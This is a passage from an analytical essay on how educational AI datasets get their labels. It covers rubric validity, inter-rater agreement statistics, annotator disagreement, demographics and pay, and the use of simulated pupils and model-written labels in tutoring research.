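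Other subjects may call for other teaching strategies. *TACT* (2026), which concerns English tutoring, includes direct correction among its 13 strategies. If a learner writes "she goed", the best response may be to supply "went", because learners can't work out an irregular past tense by reasoning. Even in mathematics, John Sweller and other psychologists have repeatedly found that beginners often learn more from studying worked solutions than from solving the same problems unaided.

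School systems differ too. For the TIMSS 1999 Video Study, researchers filmed eighth-grade mathematics lessons in seven places, including Hong Kong and Japan, where pupils did very well on international tests. In Hong Kong, 84 percent of the problems called for a procedure and 13 percent for connections between ideas. In Japan, 54 percent called for connections. The comparison makes it hard to treat either approach as the definition of good teaching, though it doesn't prove that the two work equally well, because test scores have many causes.

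### The case for written standards

Schools can reply that they are entitled to set standards. Voters can hold elected officials to account for deciding that pupils should learn to write standard English and defend an opinion, and universities and employers will expect both skills. The American educator Lisa Delpit argued in 1988 that leaving such expectations unspoken does the most harm to black and poor children, who have fewer chances to learn them at home. She wanted teachers to state the rules explicitly while still valuing the language children bring to school.

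This is a strong reason to teach and mark standard English, but a weaker reason to include that mark in a score that developers then use to measure how good an argument is.

A written rubric also gives critics something specific to dispute. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) notes that PERSUADE's holistic rubric is openly available and that the corpus includes demographic data, so outsiders can test a marking system for bias. PERSUADE's makers had already revised their categories after two panels of teachers and a board of researchers commented on them, though pupils apparently had no say.

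Kelly-Riley (2024) quotes the assessment researcher Caroline Gipps: "The best defense against inequitable assessment is openness." But in Kelly-Riley's own work, raters of a university's writing portfolios drew partly on their perceptions of the writers' demographic backgrounds. Publishing the rubric would not reveal this, so critics also need to see how raters apply it.

### How to test a rubric

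A rubric may be no more than a convention if the only evidence for it is that annotators can apply it and other researchers have adopted it. Stronger evidence comes from outside the rubric. In a study by McCaffrey and others, for example, 180 students took separate tests of writing and critical thinking, and the researchers set out to compare computer measures of their writing with their academic results. A valid score for argument should be related to critical thinking even among students who spell equally well. But grades and other tests may share the rubric's conventions, so a correlation with them would not prove that the rubric is valid.

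An experiment could test whether essay scores depend on dialect as well as argument. Researchers would prepare two versions of each essay, with the same reasons in the same order, one in standard English and one with features of African American Language (AAL), and give them to different raters. If the AAL versions got lower scores, the scores would reflect more than argument. A school might accept that for a general writing grade, but a developer could not fairly call the score a measure of reasoning.

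For tutoring, the obvious test is whether pupils learn. Maurya and colleagues acknowledge that MRBench covers single replies and not the learning that follows. Zhou and colleagues plan to use existing sessions to estimate which tutoring moves are associated with larger learning gains. They will have to account for the possibility that tutors explain more to struggling pupils, which could make explanation look harmful even where it helps.

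Random assignment would avoid that problem. Researchers could give some of the pupils who answered 14 the full explanation and others only the question about what they did first, then set them all a similar problem a week later. If the explanation worked better, MRBench's annotators should not mark a tutor down for giving it in that situation. It might work better for beginners and worse for pupils who already partly understand brackets, in which case no single desired answer would be valid for both groups.

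## How labels are made and what happens to disagreement

Two teachers with the same codebook can read the same reply from a tutor and disagree about whether it is encouraging. One may have misread it, or they may have different ideas of what encourages a child. Either way, the makers of a dataset usually want one label, and a model trained on that label receives no information about the disagreement.

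### From separate judgements to one label

Dataset makers usually recruit annotators, train them, have them judge items independently, check how much they agree and merge their answers. *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus* (2025), which evaluates how virtual teaching assistants answer students' questions, describes most of this process. The researchers recruited two volunteers, both graduate students in education. The volunteers separately rated 20 sample answers and discussed their differences, and the researchers revised unclear parts of the rubric. The volunteers then rated the full set independently. After 80 answers, a researcher checked their agreement to catch any misunderstandings.

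Annotators are trained to judge alike. For *Exposía* (2026), a collection of students' academic writing, twelve raters (seven student helpers and five more senior researchers) attended weekly sessions to discuss difficult cases. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2026), two research assistants needed extensive discussion to agree on which students were confused and which were frustrated and just wanted the answer. They then reached what researchers call substantial agreement on each of three kinds of label. This shows that the two had learned to apply the labels in the same way, but another pair might have applied them differently.

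When there are only two annotators, they often settle disagreements by talking. The two chemistry experts in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) labelled 166 utterances, agreed 83 percent of the time and discussed the rest until they had a single ground truth. Discussion is good for catching slips, because someone who has misread a line will usually admit it. It can also favour whoever is more senior or more stubborn, and the finished labels don't show whether an annotator corrected a mistake or gave in.

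With three or more annotators, the dataset's makers can take a majority vote. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) lists three drawbacks: the minority's answers disappear, nobody can see how strong the majority was, and ties need a separate rule. If five teachers judge a reply, votes of 5 to 0 and 3 to 2 produce the same label.

### What agreement statistics measure

The simplest measure of inter-rater reliability is the percentage of items on which annotators agree. This can be misleading, because two people who answer "no" to nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

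kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labelers would agree if each kept the same proportion of yes and no answers but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers often call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, but these names are only a convention.

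Suppose two teachers judge whether each of 100 tutor turns is encouraging. They agree on 70, marking 30 yes and 40 no. The table shows two ways the 30 disagreements might split.

| | One-sided split | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Only teacher A says yes | 25 | 15 |
| Only teacher B says yes | 5 | 15 |
| Teacher A's total of yes answers | 55 | 45 |
| Teacher B's total of yes answers | 35 | 45 |
| Chance agreement | 48.5% | 50.5% |
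| Kappa | 0.42 | 0.39 |

In the one-sided case, teacher A is much more willing to call a turn encouraging. If the disagreements were random slips, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 3,000 times. Yet kappa barely changes, and it is slightly higher when the teachers differ consistently, because their different totals lower the agreement expected by chance. Readers who see only kappa can't tell whether the teachers have different outlooks or were careless, but publishing the four counts behind it would make that obvious.

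For *From Words to Wisdom*, Mim, Aeron and colleagues (2025) recorded mechanical engineering students discussing homework. Two expert annotators sorted the turns into knowledge construction (trying to understand something), task production (trying to get the work done), uncertain or other. After a pilot on five conversations, both annotators labelled six more and reached a kappa of 0.45. In 133 cases, one chose task production and the other chose "other", and the same annotator chose task production in 125 of them. That annotator also chose task production in 676 of the 726 cases where the two were split between task production and knowledge construction. Only one annotator labelled each of the remaining 21 conversations, so those labels may depend heavily on which annotator it was.

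In one disputed passage, the students discuss how long to run an experiment and what the area under a graph represents. Mim and colleagues say the correct label is knowledge construction, because the students brought in ideas that were not in the homework problem, their notes or the textbook. This sensible rule might have settled many disputes if the guidelines had included it. But adopting it means deciding what the label covers, which is different from finding that one annotator had made hundreds of mistakes. The study's best model labelled about half of the knowledge construction turns as task production. The two experts disagreed in the same way, so the model's score partly depends on whose labels count as correct.

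Researchers can overlook smaller differences too. In *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus*, the two volunteers' ratings differed by exactly one point on 11.2 percent of items. The researchers thought this was probably random variation, which they could check by counting how often each volunteer gave the higher rating.

Kappa can also be very low when annotators agree on almost everything. If two teachers each flag three of 100 replies as unclear, but never the same ones, they agree on 94 replies and have a kappa of −0.03. A similar thing happened in *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), where teachers rated feedback on essays by learners of English. On some criteria they marked the feedback as insufficient at most twice per batch, and their agreement score dropped sharply if they chose different cases. The study used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement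 to the disagreement expected by chance, and works with any number of annotators. Alpha for whether the feedback was comprehensible was −0.18 for feedback to near-beginners and 0.39 for feedback to upper-intermediate learners. One possible reason is that a fluent adult finds it hard to guess what a near-beginner will understand.

For essay scores, most researchers use quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. A three-point gap therefore counts nine times as much as a one-point gap.

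### Random error or two reasonable answers

Specialists in educational measurement usually treat disagreement between raters as error. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, attributes it to causes such as fatigue, misunderstanding and carelessness. In Uto's model, each score is the sum of a true score and an error. The true score is the average that a whole population of raters would give the essay, and one rater's error is unrelated to another's.

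Suppose that true scores account for 60 percent of the variation in one rater's scores. Averaging two raters' scores partly cancels their errors and raises the figure to 75 percent. A model that predicted every true score perfectly would correlate with the averages at only about 0.87 (the square root of 0.75), while the two raters would correlate with each other at about 0.6. A marking model can therefore agree with the average of two raters better than they agree with each other, even if it is not an especially good marker. In the noisiest of Uto's simulations, the two raters' weighted kappa was 0.48, while a perfect model could reach at most about 0.8.

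This model works well when raters make occasional slips, but it hides their prejudices. If every rater takes a point off essays with features of African American Language (AAL), the model's true score for those essays is a point lower, and averaging cannot restore the lost point. If only half the raters do so, the disagreement looks like random error, although anyone who knew the raters and the essay's dialect could have predicted it.

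In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) make the opposite case. They reviewed 346 papers on data annotation, selected from almost 31,000 that seven conferences published between 2020 and 2025. They argue that people manufacture ground truth through choices that are often invisible, and that researchers who treat disagreement as noise silence minorities. They call majority voting a site of discrimination because it usually favours a Western, white and male point of view. In one study they cite, developers could choose the make-up of a "jury" of annotators, and changing it altered 14 percent of decisions about whether comments were toxic.

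The review is good evidence that researchers keep raising these problems, but it doesn't measure how often majority voting does harm. Its search terms included "epistemic justice" and "positionality", which probably brought in many papers by critics. The largest group of papers, 99 of the 346, was about subjective judgements such as whether a post is hateful. Education was grouped with medicine, law and science, and that group had 52 papers. Who makes up the majority also varies. Most American teachers are women, so a vote among them would be unlikely to impose a male point of view.

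Reviews and studies of annotation often borrow Paul Röttger and colleagues' distinction between prescriptive and descriptive labelling. In prescriptive labelling, annotators apply somebody else's definition, so a disagreement means that one of them made a mistake or the definition is unclear. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own view, and disagreement is part of the result. "Did the tutor reveal the answer?" can be a prescriptive question, while "Would this reply encourage you?" is a descriptive one that pupils are probably better placed than researchers to answer. Dataset makers create unnecessary trouble if they ask a descriptive question and then treat the minority's answers as mistakes.

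Some disagreement comes from vague instructions. In *Data annotations as pedagogical hints*, Raumanns, Elstner and colleagues (2026) had Dutch and Danish undergraduates label medical photographs. The students labelled many of these by whether a patch of skin had no hair, some or a lot. Most of the 43 students who answered a survey recognised that personal interpretation affected the labels, but many still wanted clearer guidelines. The researchers took this as a sign that the students had not yet accepted disagreement as "a feature, not a bug". But the students' request was reasonable, because a rule about how much of the skin the hair must cover would remove much of the disagreement without losing anyone's perspective.

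### Evidence beyond agreement

In *Beyond Agreement*, Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025) argue that researchers in educational AI rely too heavily on inter-rater reliability, even though annotators who agree may share a prejudice or have judged superficially. They propose several additional checks, with examples from their own and other studies.

With *comparative judgement*, raters say which of two answers is better instead of scoring each one. In a study by Henkel and Hills, this raised Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, from 0.66 to 0.80 for short answers on reading comprehension and from 0.70 to 0.78 for recordings of pupils reading aloud. Accuracy on the short answers also rose by 13 percent. The method probably helps because raters don't need to share an idea of what a score of 3 looks like. It only ranks answers, though, so someone still has to set the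 pass mark. Raters who all dislike a dialect will also agree when they compare two essays, so high agreement doesn't rule out shared bias.

Raters can also attach several labels to one item. A team studying offensive messages recorded whether a message contained offensive words, whether it seemed offensive on a more lenient reading, and how it might come across if a member of the group concerned had said it. Essay raters could record separately whether a sentence departs from standard English and whether it is grammatical in AAL. Two raters who disagree about the mark might agree on both points.

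Expert labels are a third possibility, but the best-known figures need careful reading. In a study by Nahum and others, two experts who checked texts for factual consistency had a kappa of 0.486 when they worked separately and 0.851 after they discussed their disagreements. Thomas and colleagues call the higher figure excellent and compare it with 0.074 for crowd workers. But people are bound to agree more after discussing their disagreements, so the fair comparison with crowd workers is 0.486. The discussion may well have improved the labels, but the rise in kappa doesn't prove that it did. The experts also saw only texts on which language models had disagreed with the original label, and these were probably harder than average.

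A label has *predictive validity* if it is related to a separate measure of the same skill. Thomas and others tested this with 88 people training as tutors, who wrote what they would say to a pupil who had made a mistake and also answered multiple-choice questions on the same skill. Human scores for the written answers had a correlation of 0.421 with the multiple-choice results, compared with 0.477 for scores from LearnLM, a Google model for education. With so few people, the gap could easily be due to chance, and the researchers call the two comparable. This kind of test can check scores without assuming that the human ones are right. Its weakness is that someone who can pick out a good reply from a list may still be unable to write one.

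The most demanding test of labels is whether acting on them helps pupils learn. Tutor CoPilot, an AI system that suggests replies to human tutors, was built around strategies used by expert teachers. Tutors who had access to it asked more guiding questions, and their pupils were more likely to master the material, especially if the tutor had a low rating. This supports the strategies as a set, but Thomas and colleagues point out that the study did not relate each strategy's use to learning, so it can't show that any particular label is good. They also found no educational AI research showing that such results carry over to other settings. They challenge developers to build models that recognise tutoring moves and lose less than 0.1 in accuracy scores when applied to different pupils and platforms.

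### Ways to keep disagreement in the data

The easiest way to preserve disagreement is to publish each annotator's labels. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) uses two essay collections that differ in this respect. ASAP, from an American automated marking competition, gives two independent raters' scores for each essay. Essay-BR, which contains 6,577 practice essays for Brazil's university entrance exam, gives one set of scores per essay and doesn't identify the rater. Researchers can therefore measure how much raters disagreed in ASAP but not in Essay-BR.

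Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) ran a contest, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, using four datasets that keep every annotator's answer. In one dataset, four people rated how sarcastic it was to answer "hi" with "hi", on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave it 1, 3, 1 and 2, so the published label is 50 percent for 1 and 25 percent each for 2 and 3. Contestants could try to predict these percentages or each annotator's answer.

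Publishing individual labels carries a privacy risk. Two of the contest's datasets had only four annotators each, and the organisers released each annotator's age, gender, nationality and education. A colleague could probably identify them. Teachers who label pupils' essays for a research project might not want their school to know how harshly they mark.

Developers can train a model on the percentage of annotators who chose each label. Suppose three of five teachers call a tutor's reply encouraging. If the label is a plain "yes", the training penalty is 0.51 when the model gives "yes" a probability of 60 percent and 0.05 when it gives 95 percent, so training pushes the model towards certainty. If the label is 60 percent yes and 40 percent no, the penalties for the same two predictions are 0.67 and 1.23. The penalty is lowest at exactly 60 percent, so the model learns to reflect the teachers'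 disagreement.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) goes further and argues that when the uncertainty is genuine, "the annotation distribution is the ground truth". This claim is too strong for small panels. If 60 percent of all teachers would call a reply encouraging, the majority of a random panel of five would still vote "no" almost a third of the time. Many educational datasets have only two annotators, so the recorded support for a label can only be none, half or all. The percentages also mix mistakes with real differences of opinion.

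One of the contest's datasets offers a way to separate mistakes from reasonable disagreement. Four annotators labelled whether one sentence follows from another and explained each label. They then read all the explanations, including their own, and judged whether each was valid. A label that its own annotator later rejects is probably a mistake, while one that other annotators accept is a reasonable alternative. Teachers could do the same with a few hundred disputed tutor turns.

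Other researchers train models to predict each annotator's answers separately. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites several studies in which this worked better than training on the majority's answer. For a marking system, though, somebody would still have to choose which predicted rater to follow.

Annotators can also state where their judgement comes from. Positionality is how a person's social position and experience affect what they notice and how they judge it. In *"Label from Somewhere"*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to rate the fairness of short texts, indicate which parts of their identity felt relevant, highlight the words that influenced them and explain their reasoning. This is close to Haraway's proposal that people say where they are looking from. Some workers became more aware of the limits of their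 own view, and some changed their minds. The researchers didn't test whether the resulting labels were better or whether a model could use them. They also excluded two people who answered in Spanish, because they could not reliably interpret those responses.

### Whether to balance annotators by demographics

Race, gender and age are poor predictors of how a given person will judge a text. Recruiting annotators in balanced numbers by these characteristics may therefore do little to address any effect of positionality on labels.

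In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on about 147,000 ratings of qualities such as politeness and offensiveness, made by 2,614 annotators. Its predictions improved a little when it was also given each annotator's age, gender, race and education, and much more when it was given an ID number for each annotator, because it could then learn that person's rating habits. For annotators it had not seen in training, the demographic details gave practically no benefit. The small improvement from these details had come mainly from annotators with an unusual combination of characteristics, which identified them much as an ID number would.

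Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, used a statistical model that allowed for each annotator's general tendency to rate high or low. In the two datasets they analysed in full, one on hate speech and one on offensive comments, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself, but some mattered in combination with the text. For example, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) found that demographics predicted people's verdicts better than other things they had disclosed about themselves, but not as well as five similar comments they had written before. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), education and political knowledge did not reliably identify the better annotators of political texts.

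Maurer and colleagues, however, cite some studies that found differences between annotators by race, gender, age or country. In one, more conservative annotators gave higher toxicity ratings to posts in African American English. This is relevant to essay marking, but it concerns annotators' attitudes, which balancing them by race or age would control only indirectly. None of these studies involved teachers judging pupils' work.

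A teacher's background can matter when a panel votes, even if it only weakly predicts individual answers. If 60 percent of teachers from one background would accept a sentence, compared with 40 percent from another, knowing a teacher's background would let you guess their answer correctly only 60 percent of the time. But a panel of nine teachers from the first group would accept the sentence about 73 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for nine from the second. The results on unseen annotators suggest that gaps this large and consistent are uncommon, at least in the tasks researchers have tested, but drawing a panel entirely from one group is still a needless risk.

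Balancing the pool of raters also does little for a small minority if the majority decides each label. If one rater in nine knows that "he be working" is grammatical in AAL and the other eight treat it as an error, it will be labelled an error. It would be better to recruit several raters who know the dialect, test them on sample sentences and let them decide whether such phrases are grammatical.

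Recruiting people with relevant experience may not be enough by itself. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked 104 people to rate the harmfulness of ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender. Those with direct experience of the subject found the posts more relevant to them but did not rate them as more harmful. Before rating, some participants, with and without such experience, talked briefly with a chatbot about their lives and read a summary of what they had said. Their average harm rating was 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for the others, and they agreed with one another less.

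The conversation may have reminded labelers of useful knowledge, or it may have hinted that the researchers expected them to find harm. The researchers argue that the drop in agreement counts against a hint, but this is weak evidence because some people respond to hints more than others. The researchers also chose posts that people with different backgrounds were likely to read differently, so the effect would probably be smaller on ordinary material.

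### Pay and working conditions

These methods take time that someone has to pay for. The workers in Arzberger and colleagues' study spent an average of 32 minutes on two rounds of judgements. At £9 an hour, which the platform considers a good wage, that comes to about £4.80 each. Some found it emotionally demanding to reveal so much about themselves. Participants in the chatbot study earned 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour.

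Crowd workers often earn less per hour than the advertised rate. *The Consensus Trap* cites an estimate that they spend 33 percent of their time on unpaid tasks such as searching for work. If so, a job advertised at £9 an hour pays about £6 once that time is counted. Most labelling software also requires a desktop computer, which excludes the roughly 60 percent of potential workers in emerging economies who have only a smartphone.

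Working conditions can affect the labels. According to the studies that Munir and colleagues review, workers who fear that a client will refuse to pay try to guess what the client wants, and they give safe, generic answers when time is short. If the client also checks quality by comparing each worker's answers with the majority's, workers who honestly hold a minority view risk losing money. High agreement may then reflect only workers' skill at predicting one another's answers. A client could reduce this pressure by paying workers for their time and rejecting work only when it fails on items with an undisputed answer.

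Most of this evidence comes from crowd platforms. Educational labels often come from teachers, research assistants and graduate students, who may care more about the subject and have time to discuss it, but may face other pressures. The two annotators in *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus* were unpaid volunteers trained by one of the study's authors, and one of the two experts in *From Words to Wisdom* was a co-author. A student helper may find it hard to keep disagreeing with the researcher who designed the codebook, particularly if that researcher will later write them a reference.

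### Does fair marking require consistency?

Teachers and exam boards have a strong objection to preserving disagreement. Two equally good essays should get the same mark, whoever reads them. When markers have different perspectives, a pupil could get a lower mark just because of who read the essay.

Measurement specialists have ways to reduce the luck. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates each rater's severity together with the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the tasks:

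log(probability of a score / probability of the score below) = ability − difficulty − severity − threshold

The threshold reflects how hard it is to reach that score from the one below. If a pupil has an even chance of getting a 4 instead of a 3 from an average rater, a rater who is one unit more severe reduces that chance to 27 percent. An exam board that knows a rater's severity can adjust the marks, but it has to keep checking because severity can drift over time. The basic model gives each rater a single severity for all essays. If a rater is harsh only towards essays in AAL, the board needs an extra term for that combination of rater and language, which it can estimate only if it has kept the individual scores and some record of the essays' language.

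Munir and colleagues use two Sanskrit terms to distinguish *niti*, justice as following the same rules for everyone, from *nyaya*, justice in what actually happens to people. Consistent marking satisfies *niti* but can still fail *nyaya*, for example when a rule takes a point off every essay in AAL. The pupils who write those essays need a better rule that is still applied to everyone, because without consistency their marks would depend on which rater they got.

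An exam board has to give each pupil a single mark, but it could store both raters' scores. It could award the average and call in a third rater whenever the two scores differ by more than a point. A developer could train a marking model on the separate scores to identify essays on which teachers would probably disagree and send them to a person. A pupil whose essay is on the border between pass and fail would then have evidence to support an appeal.

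## Simulated pupils and labels written by models

To collect tutoring conversations from children, developers have to find the children, ask their parents for permission and pay people to label the results. Language models can replace much of this work. Real teachers or an AI tutor can talk to a simulated pupil, which is a model prompted to play one, and another model can assign the labels. FineWeb-Edu's classifier was already trained on a model's ratings of web pages, but people wrote most of those pages. In a simulated dialogue, a model may write the child's words as well as label the conversation.

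### Teachers talking to Jamie

In *CONVOLEARN*, Sharma, Pea and Subramonyam (2026) used models both to simulate pupils and to write labels. They wanted data for training tutors that draw out a pupil's ideas before explaining anything. They reworded 60 multiple-choice questions from a California middle-school Earth science test as questions a pupil might ask, such as what the best evidence is that the continents once lay in different places.

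The researchers then recruited 500 certified American teachers through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. They randomly assigned each teacher two of 21 techniques to practise. The techniques belong to six dimensions of good dialogue, including metacognition (getting pupils to think about their own thinking) and cultural responsiveness (connecting the subject to a pupil's background). Teachers read definitions and examples, took a quiz, which 72 failed, and held six conversations of 20 turns each. The 323 who finished everything averaged 10.9 years' experience.

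Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the pupil, "Jamie", in every conversation. Its instructions describe "a confused but eager student" in seventh grade, aged 12 or 13, who replies in one or two sentences and uses no technical term until the teacher has taught it. They don't mention a family, a home language or a place. They include the teaching approach the teacher had to practise, marked as not visible to Jamie. But a language model processes everything in its instructions, so Jamie may have cooperated with the approach more readily than a child would. About 61 percent of the teachers rated Jamie's realism 4 or 5 out of 5.

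This produced 3,076 conversations. The researchers removed those with fewer than ten turns by the teacher, which left 2,786. They then removed conversations in which the teacher had pressed too few keys for the amount of text, a sign of pasting in replies written by AI, and this left 2,600. Removing duplicates and errors left 2,155, and a safety check by two models removed another 21, so the full dataset has 2,134 dialogues.

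### What the quality cut removed

GPT-4o and Claude Haiku scored every dialogue for how well the teacher had used the assigned approach and whether the conversation felt complete. They also flagged problems such as vagueness or artificiality. Agreement between the two models' scores, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.68. When their scores differed by a point or less, the researchers took the average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved larger differences, which occurred for about 10 percent of the effectiveness scores. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this is somewhat circular, since Haiku and Sonnet come from the same company.

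Their high-quality set keeps 1,250 dialogues and leaves out those with low scores or a problem that both models flagged. The table shows how this changed each dimension. The last column is calculated from the published shares.

| Dimension | Techniques, out of 21 | Share of all 2,134 dialogues | Share of the 1,250 kept | Proportion kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive engagement | 4 | 23.5% | 27.6% | 69% |
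| Formative assessment | 3 | 13.6% | 15.6% | 67% |
| Accountability | 3 | 12.9% | 13.1% | 59% |
| Power dynamics | 3 | 13.4% | 12.9% | 56% |
| Metacognition | 6 | 27.6% | 24.5% | 52% |
| Cultural responsiveness | 2 | 9.0% | 6.3% | 41% |
| All dialogues | 21 | 100% | 100% | 59% |

Of roughly 192 dialogues on cultural responsiveness in the full dataset, 79 were kept. Sharma and colleagues say that this dimension was the hardest to carry out authentically, because teachers struggled to connect the content to a simulated pupil of unknown background. They also use this difficulty to explain the dimension's small share of the full dataset, but cultural responsiveness has only two of the 21 techniques, so an even spread would have given it 9.5 percent, close to the actual 9.0. Their explanation fits the later drop to 79 dialogues much better.

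In one of the paper's examples, a teacher hopes to explain why some sunlight never reaches the ground, and asks Jamie to think of something "from your culture" that acts as a protective layer. Jamie suggests a jacket, then sunscreen, and later a sponge that Jamie's mother uses for spills. These are decent analogies, but they have little to do with any particular culture. In another dialogue, about earthquakes, Jamie mentions a grandfather's story about a catfish. The story resembles a Japanese legend in which a giant catfish shakes the earth, but the instructions didn't mention a grandfather, so the model invented him.

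The figures could mean that the two scoring models were biased against teaching that mentions culture, or that they correctly identified weak conversations. It is fair to call a question about Jamie's culture "artificial" when Jamie doesn't have one, and in that case the fault lies with the simulated pupil. To tell the two explanations apart, teachers would have to score a mixture of kept and rejected dialogues without seeing the models' scores. If they rated the rejected ones just as highly, the scoring models would be at fault. Sharma and colleagues later recruited more teachers, but those teachers rated conversations produced by AI tutors. Either way, anyone who trains a tutor on the high-quality set gives it fewer than 80 examples of culturally responsive teaching.

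### What a model learned from the dialogues

The researchers fine-tuned three small open models on the high-quality set and picked the best, Mistral-7B, using a classifier trained on the dataset's own scores. Then 31 other teachers compared its short conversations with Jamie against those of two commercial models, without knowing which was which. The average scores on a five-point scale were 3.49 for Mistral, 3.56 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.82 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The gap between Mistral and Claude could easily be due to chance, but Gemini's lead over Mistral probably isn't.

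This is a respectable result for such a small model, though newer models have since replaced both competitors. But the teachers didn't rate Mistral without fine-tuning, so the study can't show how much the dataset improved it. The classifier also has an odd weakness, which appeared when the team tried different versions of Jamie. It gave the tutor a higher score with a bored pupil who mostly typed things like "idk" (4.36) than with an engaged one (4.08). Sharma and colleagues explain that the classifier gives higher scores to the more focused turns that tutors produce after short, passive replies.

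To check whether the dataset captures anything about real teaching, they also trained another model to predict the dialogues' scores and applied it to the NCTE maths lessons, which experts had already coded for quality. The statistically significant correlations between the model's scores and the experts' codes ranged from 0.118 to 0.258, so the scores account for between about 1 and 7 percent of the variation in those codes. The highest correlation was with how far the lesson's tasks made pupils reason.

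Some weakness is to be expected, because the dataset covers one-to-one Earth science and the lessons are whole-class maths. The researchers argue that a match across such different settings is unlikely to be superficial, but a simple habit such as asking many questions could carry over. The model's scores for three dimensions all correlated with the experts' codes in nearly the same pattern, so they may reflect one general quality. The expert measure that sounds closest to the dataset's purpose, how well the teacher uses dialogue to build understanding, had correlations of 0.04 or less. The team left cultural responsiveness out of this test because a transcript lacks the cues needed to judge it.

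### What simulated pupils get wrong

Teachers often find simulated pupils convincing. The teachers who made the GeoDial geometry conversations rated their simulated pupils 4.52 out of 5 for realism on average. In interviews, however, five of them told Pal Chowdhury and colleagues that the pupils were slightly more engaged than real ones and showed less emotion. *StudentSim* (2026) summarises similar complaints from other teachers, who found model pupils too attentive, emotionally flat, too sophisticated in their language and inconsistent from one turn to the next.

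Asking teachers whether a simulated message seems realistic is a weak test, because they can only say whether a child might have written it. Scarlatos and colleagues gave models the beginning of a real maths chat from Eedi, had them write the pupil's next message, and compared it with what the pupil actually wrote. The table shows two of their seven measures.

| Simulated pupil | Same kind of message as the real pupil | Same error, when the real pupil made one |
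|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with simple instructions | 50% | 2% |
| GPT-5 mini, told how its messages would be judged | 58% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1, given a summary of how this pupil behaved in this chat | 51% | 19% |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned on real chats | 67% | 7% |
| The same Llama, trained further on preferences between messages | 68% | 5% |

Models working only from instructions were correct too often and too wordy. GPT-4.1 wrote 10.89 words per message when it had an example chat to follow, while real pupils wrote 4.11. When a tutor asked whether one pupil was happy to enter an answer, the pupil typed "yes", while GPT-5 mini wrote a punctuated sentence that thanked the tutor and named the option. Fine-tuning on real chats fixed much of this but made the messages too short, at 2.28 words each in the final version. Even the fine-tuned models rarely made typing mistakes, and they wrote in much the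 same way for every pupil, although some real pupils were chatty and others sounded helpless throughout.

The low figures for errors need careful interpretation. Nobody could predict exactly which mistake a particular child will make next, and Scarlatos and colleagues say they don't know what the best achievable score would be. A simulated pupil could make a different mistake from the real one and still be realistic. Most of the scoring also relied on other models, though these agreed well with three people experienced in teaching or tutoring maths. The surplus of correct answers is harder to excuse, because it appears in the overall pattern and doesn't depend on predicting what any one child will do next.

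How a simulated pupil gives up a mistake matters even more for training a tutor. A child who gets 14 for 3 × (4 + 2) should be more likely to change their mind after a comment about brackets than after one about carrying digits. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested seven models told to hold a particular misconception and found that they dropped it at nearly the same high rate whatever feedback they received. A tutor trained on such pupils gets nearly as much credit for a vague or misdirected comment as for a good diagnosis.

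*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends specifying exactly which concepts and strategies a simulated pupil can use, and which misconceptions cause its errors. Jamie's instructions tell the model not to show more knowledge than "a struggling student would have", but don't specify what that knowledge is. Instructions may not be enough, since *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) describes research in which models told to struggle at a certain level still did well on the tasks. It also cites a study in which basing simulated pupils on records of earlier learning made them considerably more accurate. *StudentSim* does something similar by training each simulator on one real learner's data. This approach needs data from real children, which many developers use simulation to avoid.

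Pal Chowdhury and colleagues say they used simulated pupils to avoid problems of privacy and consent, speed up the work and reduce small talk. To get believable mistakes, they collected wrong answers from smaller models that had actually failed to solve the problem. The teachers they interviewed found these initial confusions largely indistinguishable from those of real pupils. This seems a reasonable way to study how teachers respond to a given error, but developers can learn much less from it about how children respond to teachers.

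### When one model labels for another

Some datasets consist of conversations with no human participants. Pal, Ji and Srihari (2026), in *DICE*, wanted to train a tutor model to keep quiet when appropriate. They started from SocraTeach, a synthetic collection of maths tutoring dialogues, and used a language model to write easier and harder versions of its problems. They then gave GPT-5 each pupil's response, the correct answer and the worked solution, and had it choose the tutor's next move from six options, such as accepting the answer and moving on, repairing the arithmetic or asking the pupil to justify a step.

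This gave 25,121 labels, which the researchers cut to 20,477 by removing duplicates and cases where GPT-5's diagnosis of the response contradicted its chosen action, for example when it called an answer wrong but accepted it. The second filter tests only for consistency. If GPT-5 mistook a correct answer for a wrong one and prescribed an arithmetic repair, the two labels would agree and stay in the dataset. Two people checked 50 sets of the maths problems, but the researchers describe no similar check of the action labels.

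The team next estimated whether each recommended action was worth taking:

value of an action = average progress after the action − average progress after simply accepting and moving on

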